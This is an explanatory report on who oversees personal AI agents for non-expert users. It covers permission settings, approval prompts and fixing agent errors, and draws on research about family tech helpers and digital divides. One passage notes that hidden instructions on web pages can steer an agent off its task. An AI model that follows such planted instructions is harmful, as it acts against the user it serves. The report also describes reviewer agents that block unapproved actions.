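# Who oversees AI agents for non-expert users

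## What overseeing a personal AI agent involves

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a private individual by taking a series of actions on a computer, account or website. While a chatbot can explain why a phone bill has gone up, an agent with access to the right accounts can find the bill, compare it with last month's and write to the phone company. Overseeing an agent means setting its limits, approving or stopping its actions, and noticing and correcting its errors.

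Companies that use agents have staff for much of this oversight. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), administrators of the company's large business accounts manage which tools the agent can connect to and what actions it can take. A private account has no administrator, so the subscriber is in charge. That person may well be a lay user, meaning someone who uses an agent for private purposes and has no technical training in it.

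### The agents on sale in late 2026

The large AI companies released a series of personal agents in 2026. Meta launched Muse in September, at first only for adults in the US. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests thinking of it as a computer on Meta's servers that can control the user's email and calendar. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, according to a Meta blog post, Muse can fill out forms and negotiate on a user's behalf.

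OpenAI has two such products. ChatGPT Work, available since July, does a defined job across the user's apps and files and can repeat it on a schedule. Dots, released at the end of September, handle ongoing responsibilities, such as monitoring an inbox. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026).

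Google's Gemini Spark works inside Gmail and Google's other office programs. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Spark is an agentic AI assistant* gives the example of checking credit card bills for hidden fees every month. Anthropic's Claude Cowork keeps working on an assignment after the user closes the laptop. In October, Anthropic added Claude Duet, which checks email and calendars every few hours and drafts replies. Duet is less of a household product than the others. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, describes it as an app for professionals and small-business owners, and it still has a waiting list. People with some technical confidence can also install open-source agents such as OpenClaw on their own machines.

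The price of access to OpenAI's Dots agents has fallen quickly. They first came with ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December 2026, OpenAI added them to the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). OpenAI now advertises them for household tasks. In its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. It also finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

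Joan, an invented but ordinary customer, is 74, retired, and lives alone in the US. She already pays for ChatGPT Plus, so she creates a dot to sort her email, watch her bills, and buy what she needs for the house. These tasks are all within what OpenAI advertises.

### The five tasks of oversight

In Joan's arrangement, someone has to choose and install the agent, set its limits, approve its actions, notice its errors, and undo any harm. These five tasks require different knowledge and come up at very different times.

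Joan chooses and installs an agent once, or once every few years. She has to know which products exist, which of them work with her email provider, and what they cost. Altoona Mirror's *How to best use your new AI agent* (2026), a beginner's guide, warns that the differences between companies' products can overwhelm a newcomer. Some agents are free, some need a subscription, and others are still in testing. The guide's main advice is to use several agents together, because no single one does everything. That may be sensible for a consultant, but it would leave Joan with more subscriptions and a separate set of permissions to manage for each agent.

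She also has to connect her accounts, a step Google has tried to remove. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) promises a link to Gmail "with zero setup required". That spares a lay user the most technical part of the job, but it also removes an obvious moment to ask whether an agent should be reading all that mail.

Setting limits should come before the agent starts work. The choices about which accounts, files, tools and money it can reach make up its configuration. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels of permission:

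- At the strictest level, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything in the app or changes anything.
- At the next, it reads without asking but asks before making changes.
- At the third, it takes low-risk actions by itself.
- At the loosest, it can do everything the app supports without asking. OpenAI leaves this level out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for a single app.

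Dots also have what OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls Custom Rules, which let users set their own preferences. Standing rules like these are permissions or prohibitions set in advance, so they apply without a new question each time. For example, Joan might set a rule that her dot never spends more than $50 without asking her.

To choose well among these settings, Joan needs to know what is in her accounts and what an agent could do with it. She also has to guess which actions OpenAI counts as "low-risk". OpenAI gives examples of actions that may need extra review, such as sending a message, deleting a file, changing a security setting and making a purchase. The examples don't include moving an email out of the inbox, though a misplaced email can harm a pensioner more than a mistaken purchase.

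If Joan gets nervous and switches her email to the strictest level, ChatGPT still has access to the account. She has to disconnect it separately, and the email provider may also have its own unlinking control. Other settings control what the dot remembers about her and whether OpenAI trains its models on her data. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a piece of consumer security advice, lists four things to check before a dot signs in anywhere: the websites it may open, the password manager it uses, its memory, and the training setting. These checks are not difficult for someone who knows that the settings exist, but Joan has to repeat them whenever she opens a new account or gives the dot a new job, and it is easy to forget.

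Joan approves actions while the agent is working, at times she does not choose. A permission prompt names the app and the proposed action, and she allows or refuses it. She already knows most of what she needs to decide, such as whether she wants a new kettle and whether she owes the plumber $180. She may be less sure whether the web address on the screen belongs to the shop or to somebody imitating it.

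Joan must also understand how much each approval covers. "Allow once" covers a single action, while "Always allow", where ChatGPT offers it, also covers later ones, so a hurried answer becomes a standing rule. Similarly, after she approves a website login once, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or she clears the cookies, as Xcelcor explains.

An agent that works in the background all day still needs a person to check on it, because answering its requests late can cause problems. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, when a scheduled task in ChatGPT Work reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user has reviewed it. With a similar arrangement, a bill could go unpaid while Joan is away at her sister's. Requests can also expire, as in a sample conversation in Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, where a request to pay a $640 permit fee expires in eight minutes.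 In *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google advises Spark users to check their tasks regularly in case the agent needs something from them.

There is no fixed time for noticing errors. Suppose the dot finds Joan a cheaper internet contract and she approves the switch. The price is right and the new company is genuine. Five weeks later she discovers that the new contract has no landline, which her emergency alarm relied on. This is a delegation failure, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect or want. The agent could have asked about the alarm in a prompt only if it had known about it. Or suppose the dot files a letter from her pension fund among the newsletters. Joan would have to notice that something is missing from her inbox, which is much harder than spotting a wrong figure on a bill.

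To oversee an agent, a user mainly needs a sense of what should have happened, which comes from knowing her own life. Some technical knowledge also helps, because she has to find the agent's record of its work. In Spark, users open the thread for a task and a panel beside it to see its progress, permissions and schedule. A few errors have causes that most lay users would never think of. For example, a web page can contain hidden instructions that steer an agent off its task. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but don't remove it.

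People also overlook things when they work without an agent. Caplan (2026), a journalist who is testing a dozen agents, writes in *How I'm Using AI Agents* that an agent alerted him to an important contract he had missed. Joan's dot may well catch a bill that she would have forgotten. Whether she is better off overall depends partly on what happens when the dot makes mistakes of its own.

Somebody has to notice harm before it can be undone. Joan can pause her dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, but a pause only prevents further actions and doesn't reverse earlier ones. To sort out the internet contract, she has to ring the new company, the firm that runs the alarm, and perhaps the old company as well. For an unwanted purchase, she depends on the shop's return policy or her bank. She can't take back an email that has gone to the wrong person. She therefore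 needs some technical knowledge (how to stop the agent and cut off its access) and some ordinary knowledge (whom to complain to and by what date). A return period usually runs from the purchase or delivery, not from the day she finds the mistake, so mistakes are harder to fix when she notices them late. The dot could help by drafting the complaint, but Joan would then be relying on the agent that caused the trouble to help repair it.

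### How many people use these agents privately

The best recent figure comes from Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on an earnings call that over 10 million people in the US and Canada had created a Muse agent by 21 October 2026, about six weeks after launch. That is roughly one adult in thirty in the two countries. Shao reports him as saying that roughly one in four of these people uses the agent on a typical day, which would be about 2.5 million people a day.

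This is a company's own count of people who set up its product. It doesn't show how many of them connected a bank card or an email account, or how many are in Joan's position and how many work in software. There seems to be no independent survey yet of private agent use. The total is probably higher by now, because Muse is only one product and dots had not reached the $20 plan when Zuckerberg spoke.

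OpenAI said in July that more than 5 million people use Codex, its coding agent, every week, and that more than 1 million use it for work outside software development. Adding these workplace figures to Meta's number would mix people at home with office staff, who may have support from an IT department. Counts of chatbot users are no substitute, because someone who only reads a chatbot's answers has no purchases to approve and no access to revoke.

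### Who might do the work

Will lay users do each of the five tasks themselves, will a helper, the supplier or software do it for them, or will it go undone?

Suppliers mostly describe the user as in charge. OpenAI says users of dots choose what the agent can do on its own, review its work and change its direction. Joan might manage this well, because she knows better than anyone what she owes, what she wants to buy and which letters matter.

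She may also have a helper, meaning anyone who sets up, explains or repairs technology for a lay user, whether as a favour, as a volunteer or for pay. A warm expert, a term from research on home computing, is a relative, friend or neighbour who has more technical skill and also knows the person's life. Joan's nephew, who picked out her laptop and knows about the alarm on the landline, is a warm expert. The technician at the computer shop, who doesn't know about the alarm, is a helper but not a warm expert. If the nephew logs in to Joan's account and changes the dot's permissions himself, that is proxy use, which means doing something online for another person, often through that person's account. He could do the whole setup in an afternoon at Christmas, but he is unlikely to be with her when a payment request is about to expire.

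The supplier, the company that provides the agent, does part of the oversight whether or not Joan is aware of it. It decides which actions count as low-risk. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action without showing the user a prompt.

An automated reviewer may do some of the work. This is software, usually another AI model, that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Meta runs a second agent, Sentinel, alongside Muse to help prevent actions the user has not approved (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). OpenAI has a separate check before dots act. Some users set up their own reviewer, such as one quoted in the Altoona Mirror guide who has a second agent criticise the first one's work. Software can check every action at any hour, which a relative will not do. But a check for unapproved actions would not have stopped Joan's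 new internet contract, because Joan approved it.

It is also possible that nobody does the work. Joan leaves the permissions as they were on the first day and taps "Allow" without checking, because the last twenty requests were fine. She doesn't notice that the letter from the pension fund is still among the newsletters.

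## How family and friends kept home computers working

American households began buying computers in the 1980s and connecting them to the internet in the 1990s. Researchers used a field trial, interviews, recorded support calls and surveys to study who looked after the equipment. It was usually one family member or a friend known to be good with computers.

### The HomeNet trial

One of the earliest studies was HomeNet, a field trial that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began in Pittsburgh in 1995 to see how ordinary families would use the internet once cost and most of the technical obstacles were out of the way. *HomeNet* (Kraut, Scherlis and colleagues, 1996) reports that the researchers lent each family a computer, or sold it to them at half price, and added ready-to-use software, a modem, an extra phone line and an internet account for everyone over eight who wanted one. Each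 family also had about three hours of training, and college students staffed a telephone help desk in the evenings.

Getting started was still hard. The first 48 families asked for help 122 times in six weeks. *Usability, Help Desk Calls, and Residential Internet Usage* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 1997) lists some of the faults. One user's email froze because nobody had installed the modem, which the user hadn't realised was part of the computer. Another computer kept dialling the Giant Eagle supermarket because of a typing error in the login script. Somebody else couldn't log in because Caps Lock was on, and couldn't see the mistake because the screen hid the password.

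The trial grew to 93 families, and 89% of them needed the help desk during their first year online. Usually only one family member called it, the person with the most technical skill or enthusiasm. The researchers called this person, often a teenager, the family guru. The others took their problems to the guru, who also customised the family's computer. *Computer Help at Home* (Poole, Chetty and colleagues, 2009), a later study of informal support, explains that people asked within the family first because they didn't want to wait for help or have to describe the problem in technical terms. But some teenagers were reluctant to share what they knew, and some parents stopped wanting to ask after a bad experience.

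Kiesler and colleagues found that people who called the help desk more also used the internet more over the year, with a correlation of 0.35 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Some callers were skilled people who wanted to explore, and others were less skilled but had a definite purpose for being online. The researchers also sent out questionnaires every two months, which people could answer in private. Those who reported more difficulty in the questionnaires tended to use the internet slightly less, though the link was too weak to rule out chance. A company that judged its product by its support calls would therefore have heard much more from enthusiasts than from people who had given up.

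The researchers found the first 48 families through school newspapers, so nearly every household had a teenager who was likely to be its guru. Joan lives alone, so she has nobody at home to ask.

### How someone becomes the helper

People like her have to get help from outside the home. Poole and colleagues interviewed sixty adults who had given or received informal computer help in the past year. Forty-two mainly gave help and eighteen mainly asked for it.

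The helpers had never advertised, but family and friends turned to them after hearing about their computer skills. Some had tinkered with computers since childhood, and older helpers had learned at work or through an electronics hobby. Others were asked because they had enrolled on a computing or engineering degree, which their relatives considered qualification enough. One helper said his classmates often joked that everybody's parents thought they were getting a degree in tech support.

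Many helpers enjoyed the work at first. Teenagers won the respect of adults and sometimes earned a little money, and an electrical engineering student remembered the excitement of first fixing something for somebody. But the problems soon became repetitive, and as helpers took on adult responsibilities, they had less time to keep up with new hardware and software. They mostly carried on out of obligation to the people who asked. One man described himself as "resigned" to providing tech support. Any satisfaction he had came from knowing that it was a small part of a much bigger relationship with people such as his parents.

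Helpers tried to limit who could ask, with mixed success. The same man would not help a friend of his wife's friends. Another helper's mother kept promising her friends help, which put the helper under pressure to succeed so that she wouldn't be embarrassed. A third began charging a hundred dollars an hour to put people off, but people took the price as proof of his skill. One helper lied to the school librarian, claiming not to know how to do things like bookmark a page.

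### Whether to help, and how much

Poole and colleagues used these accounts to build two decision models, in effect flow charts of what a helper considers. One covers whether to help. Helpers think first about urgency, and in an emergency they will help anyone they know. If the problem can wait, they are more likely to help when the job looks quick, the person is close to them, or they expect to gain something, such as an interesting lesson or someone's admiration.

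The other model covers how they help, which depends mainly on how accountable the helper feels to the person asking. An acquaintance with a dull problem gets some advice from a distance. One helper described eventually giving strangers a list of companies to call, but asking friends to phone from home and trying to work through the problem with them. Parents and other close relatives could expect longer calls as well as visits, with repairs, maintenance and lessons. Some helpers admitted deliberately giving worse help to people they didn't know well, apparently because they found it awkward to refuse outright.

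Models of this type aim to predict 85 to 90% of people's decisions. Poole and colleagues refined their models against the same interviews the models explain, so it's unclear how well the models would predict the choices of a new group of helpers. The considerations are believable and recur throughout the interviews, but their exact order is less certain.

Much of the help came by phone. People rang to ask how to attach a file to an email or copy and paste text. One man's mother called him regularly about unfamiliar boxes that the operating system put on her screen. These boxes are the closest thing in these interviews to an AI agent's permission prompts, and he could deal with them from a distance as long as she read them out to him. They also usually stayed on the screen until somebody clicked on them, whereas a payment request that expires in eight minutes would give her less time to reach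 him.

Some helpers prepared for these calls by putting coloured stickers on cables and sockets, or by choosing the same equipment for a relative that they had at home so that they could go through the steps on their own machine while they talked. Only one of them used software that showed the other person's screen. That helper's family lived overseas, too far away to visit when a problem was serious.

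The more thorough help came during holiday visits. Helpers installed updates, removed spyware and scanned for viruses, and their relatives had lists of problems ready. One helper's 80-year-old uncle asked for a lesson whenever they met. They worked through spreadsheets and email, and when the uncle got confused trying to order his medicine online, the helper set up an account for him and wrote down the password. Some people saved their questions for months until a son or daughter came home from college, even if someone nearby could have answered them.

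This kind of arrangement tends to become permanent, partly because everyone tries to save the helper's time. Many people who asked for help wanted to understand the fault so they could fix it themselves next time. But they didn't want to hold the helper up, so they kept their questions to themselves or didn't ask again when an answer confused them. When the fault came back, they had to call again. A few helpers made this worse by hiding how simple the fix was. One said he never told people they only needed to switch the computer off, because they thought he was a technical genius.

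### Why people preferred relatives to professionals

People gave practical reasons for asking family and friends for help. Professional support cost money or took a long time to reach. One woman posted a question on a manufacturer's forum and never got a reply. Another person found Microsoft's telephone support fairly helpful but felt a need to ration calls, understanding that only the first two were free. A relative charged nothing, was easier to reach, and already knew what equipment was in the house and how much the person would understand.

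The term "warm expert" comes from Bakardjieva's *Internet Society* (2005), a study of how ordinary people used the internet at home. Hänninen, Taipale and Luostari (2020), in *Exploring heterogeneous ICT use among older adults*, quote her definition of the warm expert as someone who "mediates between the technological universal and the concrete situation" of a beginner he or she is close to. The "technological universal" is what works the same way for everybody, such as how to send an email, while the "concrete situation" is particular to one person, such as whom she wants to write to and what she is afraid of breaking. Someone who knows both can explain the technology in terms of the beginner's own life.

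In Bakardjieva's study, warm experts repaired things and also used their own experience to show beginners why it might be worth going online. The beginners typically preferred them to the staff of telephone helplines and computer shops, whom researchers sometimes call "cold experts".

People may even prefer a warm expert who knows less. Taipale (2019), in *Warm Experts 2.0*, reports on families in Finland, Italy and Slovenia. One Finnish man's 62-year-old mother-in-law had a relative who worked in IT, but she found his advice hard to understand. She asked her own children instead, and they showed her how to save phone numbers and turn off autocorrect.

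Professional help by phone could also go badly. In *The Home Network as a Socio-Technical System*, Poole, Edwards and Jarvis (2009) analysed recordings of 21 calls to a maker of home network equipment, all from people trying to add a wireless router to an existing network. Only three calls ended with everything connected. The technicians seemed to work from a script and couldn't see the equipment, and when a laptop wouldn't connect to the new router, they often told the caller to ring the laptop's manufacturer. One call lasted almost an hour and a half without the technician finding the cause. Another caller gave up and decided to wait for a paid technician to visit.

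Three out of 21 is low, but it doesn't show how often telephone support worked in general, because the company chose the recordings and received several thousand calls a day. Nobody recorded relatives trying to do the same job, and they might have done no better by phone.

Relatives did have a reason to keep going. In the *Computer Help at Home* interviews, one helper described trying to get his father's new Mac online. The internet provider and Apple blamed each other. To prove that the phone company was at fault, the father plugged the computer in inside the house, then where the line came in from the street, and finally where it joined the neighbourhood's connection, which was more than a support-line technician would likely have done. It didn't work at any of those points.

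### Who maintains shared equipment

Once a household had several computers sharing an internet connection, looking after them became a continuing job. For *The Work to Make a Home Network Work* (2005), Grinter, Edwards and colleagues visited seven homes with two working adults each, chosen for their fairly advanced equipment. In every home, at least one person knew a lot about networks, from a computer science degree or years of related work. That person, the household's guru, was an adult and typically set up and maintained the network. Everyone who had the job resented the time it took, and almost all could describe a change or repair that had taken days of their leisure time.

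The researchers asked both adults in each home to draw the home network separately. The one who ran the network usually drew a detailed diagram. The other often left out the router and similar equipment, or labelled it something like "network doodads". This lack of knowledge caused trouble when the household's expert was away. One man had no internet access for a week while the expert was out of town. He knew how to restart his computer and the modem, but he didn't think to restart the router, which would have solved the problem.

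General skill wasn't always enough. One person in the study felt capable of taking on some of the maintenance, but could no longer work out what was wrong with the network because they hadn't been involved when it was set up or changed. Whoever makes the initial choices may end up as the only person who can repair the result, because nobody else knows what they chose.

Visiting professionals had the same difficulty. Satellite installers commonly assumed that the sound came from the television, but in these homes it came from a separate receiver. They wouldn't leave until they had set everything up "correctly", which disabled the receiver. They knew their own product but not how the household's equipment was set up. Joan's new internet contract went wrong in much the same way. Its only problem was that her alarm needed a landline.

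Researchers call this kind of upkeep digital housekeeping, a term that Tolmie and colleagues introduced in 2007 for the work of setting up and maintaining home networks. Kennedy, Nansen and colleagues studied it in 22 households in Victoria, Australia, by interviewing people and having them show their equipment (*Digital housekeepers and domestic expertise in the networked home*, 2015). Before buying a device, one man who ran a business from home researched whether it would work with the ones he had, which could take many hours. Another man, who lived in the country with an unreliable satellite connection, had to start downloading the family's Saturday night film well in advance.

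Other jobs appeared without warning. One couple spent considerable time investigating why their wireless doorbell rang whenever they turned on the living room lights by remote control. In another home, replacing a computer meant that music no longer played through the television, and the man who was supposed to fix it hadn't yet found the time. Kennedy and colleagues compare this work to other unpaid housework, which men and women also share unevenly. It is also like housework in that it is never finished, because someone has to deal with equipment such as the router each time something else in the house changes.

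Both studies concentrate on homes with good equipment or fast connections, and every home in the American study had an expert. They provide little evidence about households where nobody took an interest in the computer.

### Why experienced users still needed help

*Warm experts for elderly users* (Olsson and Viscovi, 2018) combined a national survey of 1,264 people in Sweden with interviews with 18 Swedes aged 65 and over. Most older Swedes had been online for more than a decade by then, but even experienced users still seemed to need continuing help.

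An older person's helper was usually a close relative, often a child or grandchild, who was involved at almost every stage. The relative worked out what the older person needed, bought it, installed it and adjusted the settings. The relative later chose and downloaded apps, taught the person to use them and solved technical problems. In many families, the younger person must have effectively decided what the older one would use.

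In *Smartare digitalisering*, a Swedish report on digital services in the municipality of Vingåker, Viscovi compares a tablet with a hand blender to explain why people keep needing help. After months in a cupboard, the blender still works exactly as before. A tablet left that long needs charging and updating, and when it starts, the screens may look different and the passwords may have expired. It will also need replacing after four or five years, so people have to keep learning. Viscovi writes that even older people who are as skilled as younger users consult warm experts, though they ask about different things and their requests are often more demanding.

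Hänninen and colleagues also note that devices have become sleeker while gaining more functions and layers of menus. A phone that looks simple can therefore be harder to manage than the one it replaced.

In the early 2000s, warm experts helped people buy and install a computer and persuaded them that the internet was useful. As devices changed, so did this work, and by the time of Taipale's research in 2014 and 2015, they spent more of their effort on updates, software and apps. Most families relied on one or two people, typically in their twenties or early thirties, who helped their parents and siblings. Some grandchildren helped their grandparents without the parents being involved, particularly in Slovenia, where several generations often lived close together. Older people also helped partners of their own age. One 79-year-old Slovenian woman, who thought she knew much more about technology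 than her contemporaries, answered her partner's questions about making phone calls and was better than he was with the television.

These helpers weren't experts in everything. A 25-year-old Slovenian disliked helping with applications he didn't use himself. When his father installed a program for following share prices and asked for help, the son found an online guide and told him to look there. Others complained that their parents expected them to know everything and to answer immediately. A family's usual helper may have little more experience with a new kind of product than the person asking.

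The interviews can't show how common this help was. Poole and colleagues recruited by word of mouth and spoke only to people who had recently given or received help, which excluded anyone who struggled alone. They make no claim about how much help comes from friends and family compared with professionals. Taipale relied on people who reported on their own families, and most of them were the family's warm expert or had a sibling who was. Surveys are more useful. According to Viscovi, just over 60% of Swedes aged 65 and over say they regularly consult one or more warm experts. That figure is high, but it covers one age group in one very connected country, and the other 40% or so includes both people who can manage alone and people with nobody to ask.

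### Faults that nobody reported

Family and friends seem to have been good at buying and installing equipment and at repairing visible faults. The evidence is mostly that people said so and kept coming back to them for help. In the Swedish survey that Viscovi reports, ratings of how well warm experts teach were reasonable overall, but 52% of the older people thought the explanations went too fast, and 56% didn't get them in clear steps. There is no comparable measure of how good the repairs were.

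Much less is known about faults that nobody had complained about. Informal help nearly always began with a request. In the 2009 decision model, helpers weighed the urgency of problems that someone had already brought to them, so they would never consider a problem that no one had noticed.

In the HomeNet study, over 70% of the first 48 households called the help desk. When the researchers interviewed people at home, they found many more problems that no one had called about, according to Kiesler and colleagues. People were confused by the computer's icons, had difficulties with email and couldn't find websites that worked. Kraut and colleagues noted that some blamed themselves for what were really software bugs or overloaded servers. People who blame themselves have little reason to report a fault. These problems went unreported even though the families had a free help desk and, in many cases,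 a guru in the house.

Helpers came closest to looking for hidden faults when they did maintenance on holiday visits. A nephew who scans his aunt's computer for viruses may well find something she knew nothing about. The interviews show that helpers did this routinely, but not how often they found anything or what they missed. A virus scanner also has the advantage that its targets are roughly known in advance. If Joan's nephew ran one at Christmas, it would not flag a genuine letter from her pension fund that had been misfiled among the newsletters. To notice the mistake, he would have to read through her mail and know that she was waiting for the letter.

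## Who has a capable helper and who does not

Joan's nephew is good with computers and knows about her alarm. Other people her age have no relative to help them, or have one who knows no more about technology than they do. The best evidence about who has help comes from research on the digital divide, the inequality in people's access to technology, their skill in using it and the benefits they gain from it.

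### The three levels of the digital divide

Research on the digital divide first focused on access. In 1995, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *Falling Through the Net*, a report on the "have nots" in rural and urban America, and for some years most studies compared people who were online with people who weren't. *Multidimensional Digital Inequalities*, an article that reviews the field's history, traces this first level of the divide to that report.

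Hargittai (2002), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, argued that comparing people who were online with people who were not was becoming less useful as most Americans went online, and that researchers should also look at skill. She asked a random sample of 54 internet users from suburban New Jersey to find five things on the web, including tax forms, art by children, and a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion, with no time limit. Half the participants found all five, and only 61% found the candidate comparison. Those who found everything took between two and a half and about 30 minutes. The 18- and 19-year-olds completed every task, while people in their seventies and eighties averaged 3.3 out of five.

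The third level is about results. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The Third-Level Digital Divide*, concluded that people of higher social status benefit more from the internet because of what they achieve with it, not because they use it more. Helsper, writing for the OECD, also counts negative outcomes at this level. A personal agent might leave Joan with a lower internet bill or an alarm that no longer works.

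A good helper can make up for a lack of skill, so the supply of helpers affects all three levels. In *The Digital Divide*, Hargittai included social support networks in her definition of the divide, but researchers did little to measure them until the 2010s.

### Having someone to ask, asking, and getting help that works

In *Do the rich get digitally richer?*, Helsper and Van Deursen (2017) surveyed 1,149 Dutch internet users in November 2013. They asked whether people had someone who could help them use the internet, whether they had asked for help in the past three months, and whether they would still need help if the same problem came up again.

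About 73% said they had or might have somebody to ask, but only 47% were definite. Women and older people were more likely to have someone. Unemployed people had less than half the odds of employed people, after the researchers allowed for age, education, skill and other differences.

Some of the other 27% may have answered "no" because they didn't need help. People who were more skilled or more confident online were less likely to think anyone could help them, and Helsper and Van Deursen suggest that they may have doubted whether anyone nearby knew enough. A family's usual helper can lack help too. If Joan's nephew can't work out why her dot keeps misfiling letters, he may have nobody to ask.

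Fewer people had actually asked for help, 41% according to the survey figures, although another passage in the paper gives 30%. Nearly half of those who asked went to their children or grandchildren, and a third went to friends. Older people and less confident people were more likely to have asked, which suggests that requests came largely from those who needed help. People who lived with another internet user had about twice the odds of asking, whereas Joan would have to decide that a problem was worth a phone call.

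She would also have to realise she had a problem. In 2025, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, tested whether people would respond safely to a scam email. ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026) reports that 14% felt confident about spotting scams but failed to take a safe action. These people had little reason to ask anyone for advice.

Helsper and Van Deursen judged the quality of help by whether people expected to need it again. On this measure, older people got worse help, and age had the strongest link to quality of any factor in the analysis (a standardised coefficient of −0.31, where 0 means no link). People with more confidence in their own ability got better help. Those with a disability seem to have got worse help, though one sentence in the paper says the opposite. Education and income made no clear difference to quality, but better-off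 and better-educated people knew a wider range of formal helpers, such as colleagues and computer experts.

This measures how much the person being helped learns. A daughter who repairs everything perfectly but explains nothing would get a low score, and so would anyone who fixed a fault too obscure to be worth learning about. Not learning may not matter much for choosing and installing an agent, because Joan does it so rarely. It matters more for permission prompts, which appear when the helper is away. If her nephew sets up the dot without teaching her what "Always allow" means, he has solved only part of the problem.

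### Why skilled people tend to know skilled people

*Internet Skills, Sources of Support and Benefiting from Internet Use* (van Deursen, Courtois and van Dijk, 2014) reports an earlier Dutch survey, from September 2011, that compared 1,482 people by where they went for help. One group managed alone, one relied on family and friends, and one used formal sources such as helpdesks, courses, colleagues and computer experts.

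The people who relied on family and friends were 55 years old on average, compared with 43 for those who managed alone, and more of them had little formal education (49% against 30%). They were less skilled than both other groups at operating a browser, finding information and using the internet to reach a goal. These differences in skill were small, but they remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education. Out of ten possible benefits of being online, such as finding a job or a cheaper holiday, they had gained 3.4 on average, compared with 4.2 for those who managed alone.

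People who struggle have more reason to ask relatives for help, so it would be wrong to conclude that this help holds them back. The comparison of benefits also does not seem to adjust for age, and pensioners have less use for job advertisements.

*With a little help from my friends* (Courtois and Verdegem, 2016), a quantitative study, found that people who got help at home were relatively disadvantaged and had fewer digital resources, such as skills and equipment. People who got help from friends and colleagues were better off in both respects. The paper attributes this difference to homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. For example, an accountant who wants to try an agent can ask a colleague who already has one, while a retired cleaner may know only people who are as unsure about agents as she is.

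Asmar, van Audenhove and Mariën (2020) dispute part of this in *Social Support for Digital Inclusion*. They interviewed 85 people in Belgium in 2017 and 2018 and found that those who asked for help at home usually had the most social and economic resources. The two findings may be compatible, because "help at home" covers both a mother who asks her software engineer child and a couple who have never owned a computer and ask each other. The helper's knowledge may matter more than whether they are a relative.

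The two Dutch surveys recorded who the helpers were but not how skilled they were. People tend to associate with others like themselves, so skilled people probably have more skilled helpers than unskilled people do, but these surveys can't show how large the difference is.

Asmar and colleagues also describe a group they call the "support-deprived", who know they need help but can't find anyone to give it. They came from all age groups in the study, which covered ages 18 to 70. Most had little education. Many were unemployed, retired or chronically ill, had few social contacts and couldn't afford good equipment. The "self-supported", at the other extreme, solved their own problems and helped everyone else at home. They were mostly highly educated men between 25 and 45.

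The Belgian researchers chose people for variety, so their interviews can't show how common the support-deprived are. In the 2011 Dutch survey, only 3% said they didn't know whom to ask. The share in the whole population is probably higher, because the survey was online and people who needed help to complete it were unlikely to take part.

### Asking someone else to do it

Some people want a helper to do the task for them. Asmar and colleagues found this proxy use mainly among people over 40, particularly in older couples where one partner was more skilled or the other didn't want to go online.

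Ofcom surveyed 7,533 UK adults in autumn 2025 and describes the survey's design in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). ISPreview reports that 42% of adults without home internet had asked someone to do something online for them. The most common requests were for help with shopping (56%) and using online health services (37%). Even among those who said nothing would persuade them to go online, 45% had sought this kind of help in the past year.

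Adults without home internet are only about 6% of all UK adults, and two-thirds of them are 75 or over. The 42% of them who had asked for this help are therefore about 2.5% of all adults. That figure leaves out internet users who need help, who are the most likely to end up with an AI agent. Joan, for example, would not be counted because she has broadband and pays for ChatGPT.

Ofcom's other figures suggest that many more internet users might need help. About 21% of UK internet users are "narrow" users, who do only a limited range of things online. They are more likely to be older, female, less confident and from lower-income occupational groups. A fifth of online adults have only a smartphone. Some of these people may manage well without help, so neither figure measures how many people need a helper.

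### Who uses AI tools

To help with an agent, a relative needs some experience of AI. There are good recent surveys of who uses chatbots, though they don't show who can manage an agent's permissions. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, with these results by age:

| Age | Used chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use them daily, 2026 | Extremely or very confident, 2026 |
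|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 23% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 6% |

Generative AI use in Europe also falls steeply with age. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked people whether they had used it in the past three months. The 2025 survey covered around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* reports that 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used it, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. The survey did not cover people aged 75 and over, who may need the most help.

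AI use also varies with education and income. Euronews (2026), using the same data, found that highly educated people used AI tools most in every EU country it analysed except Ireland. People in the highest-income households were the main users in 22 countries. About a quarter of the EU population used generative AI for private purposes.

In the UK, the share of adults who use AI tools rose from 31% to 54% in a year, though Ofcom also changed its survey method. Use was highest among people aged 16 to 24, at 79%. In the foreword to its 2026 report, Ofcom says AI adoption closely follows wider digital engagement and warns that existing divides could become more entrenched.

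### Whether the people with least skill have helpers who know AI

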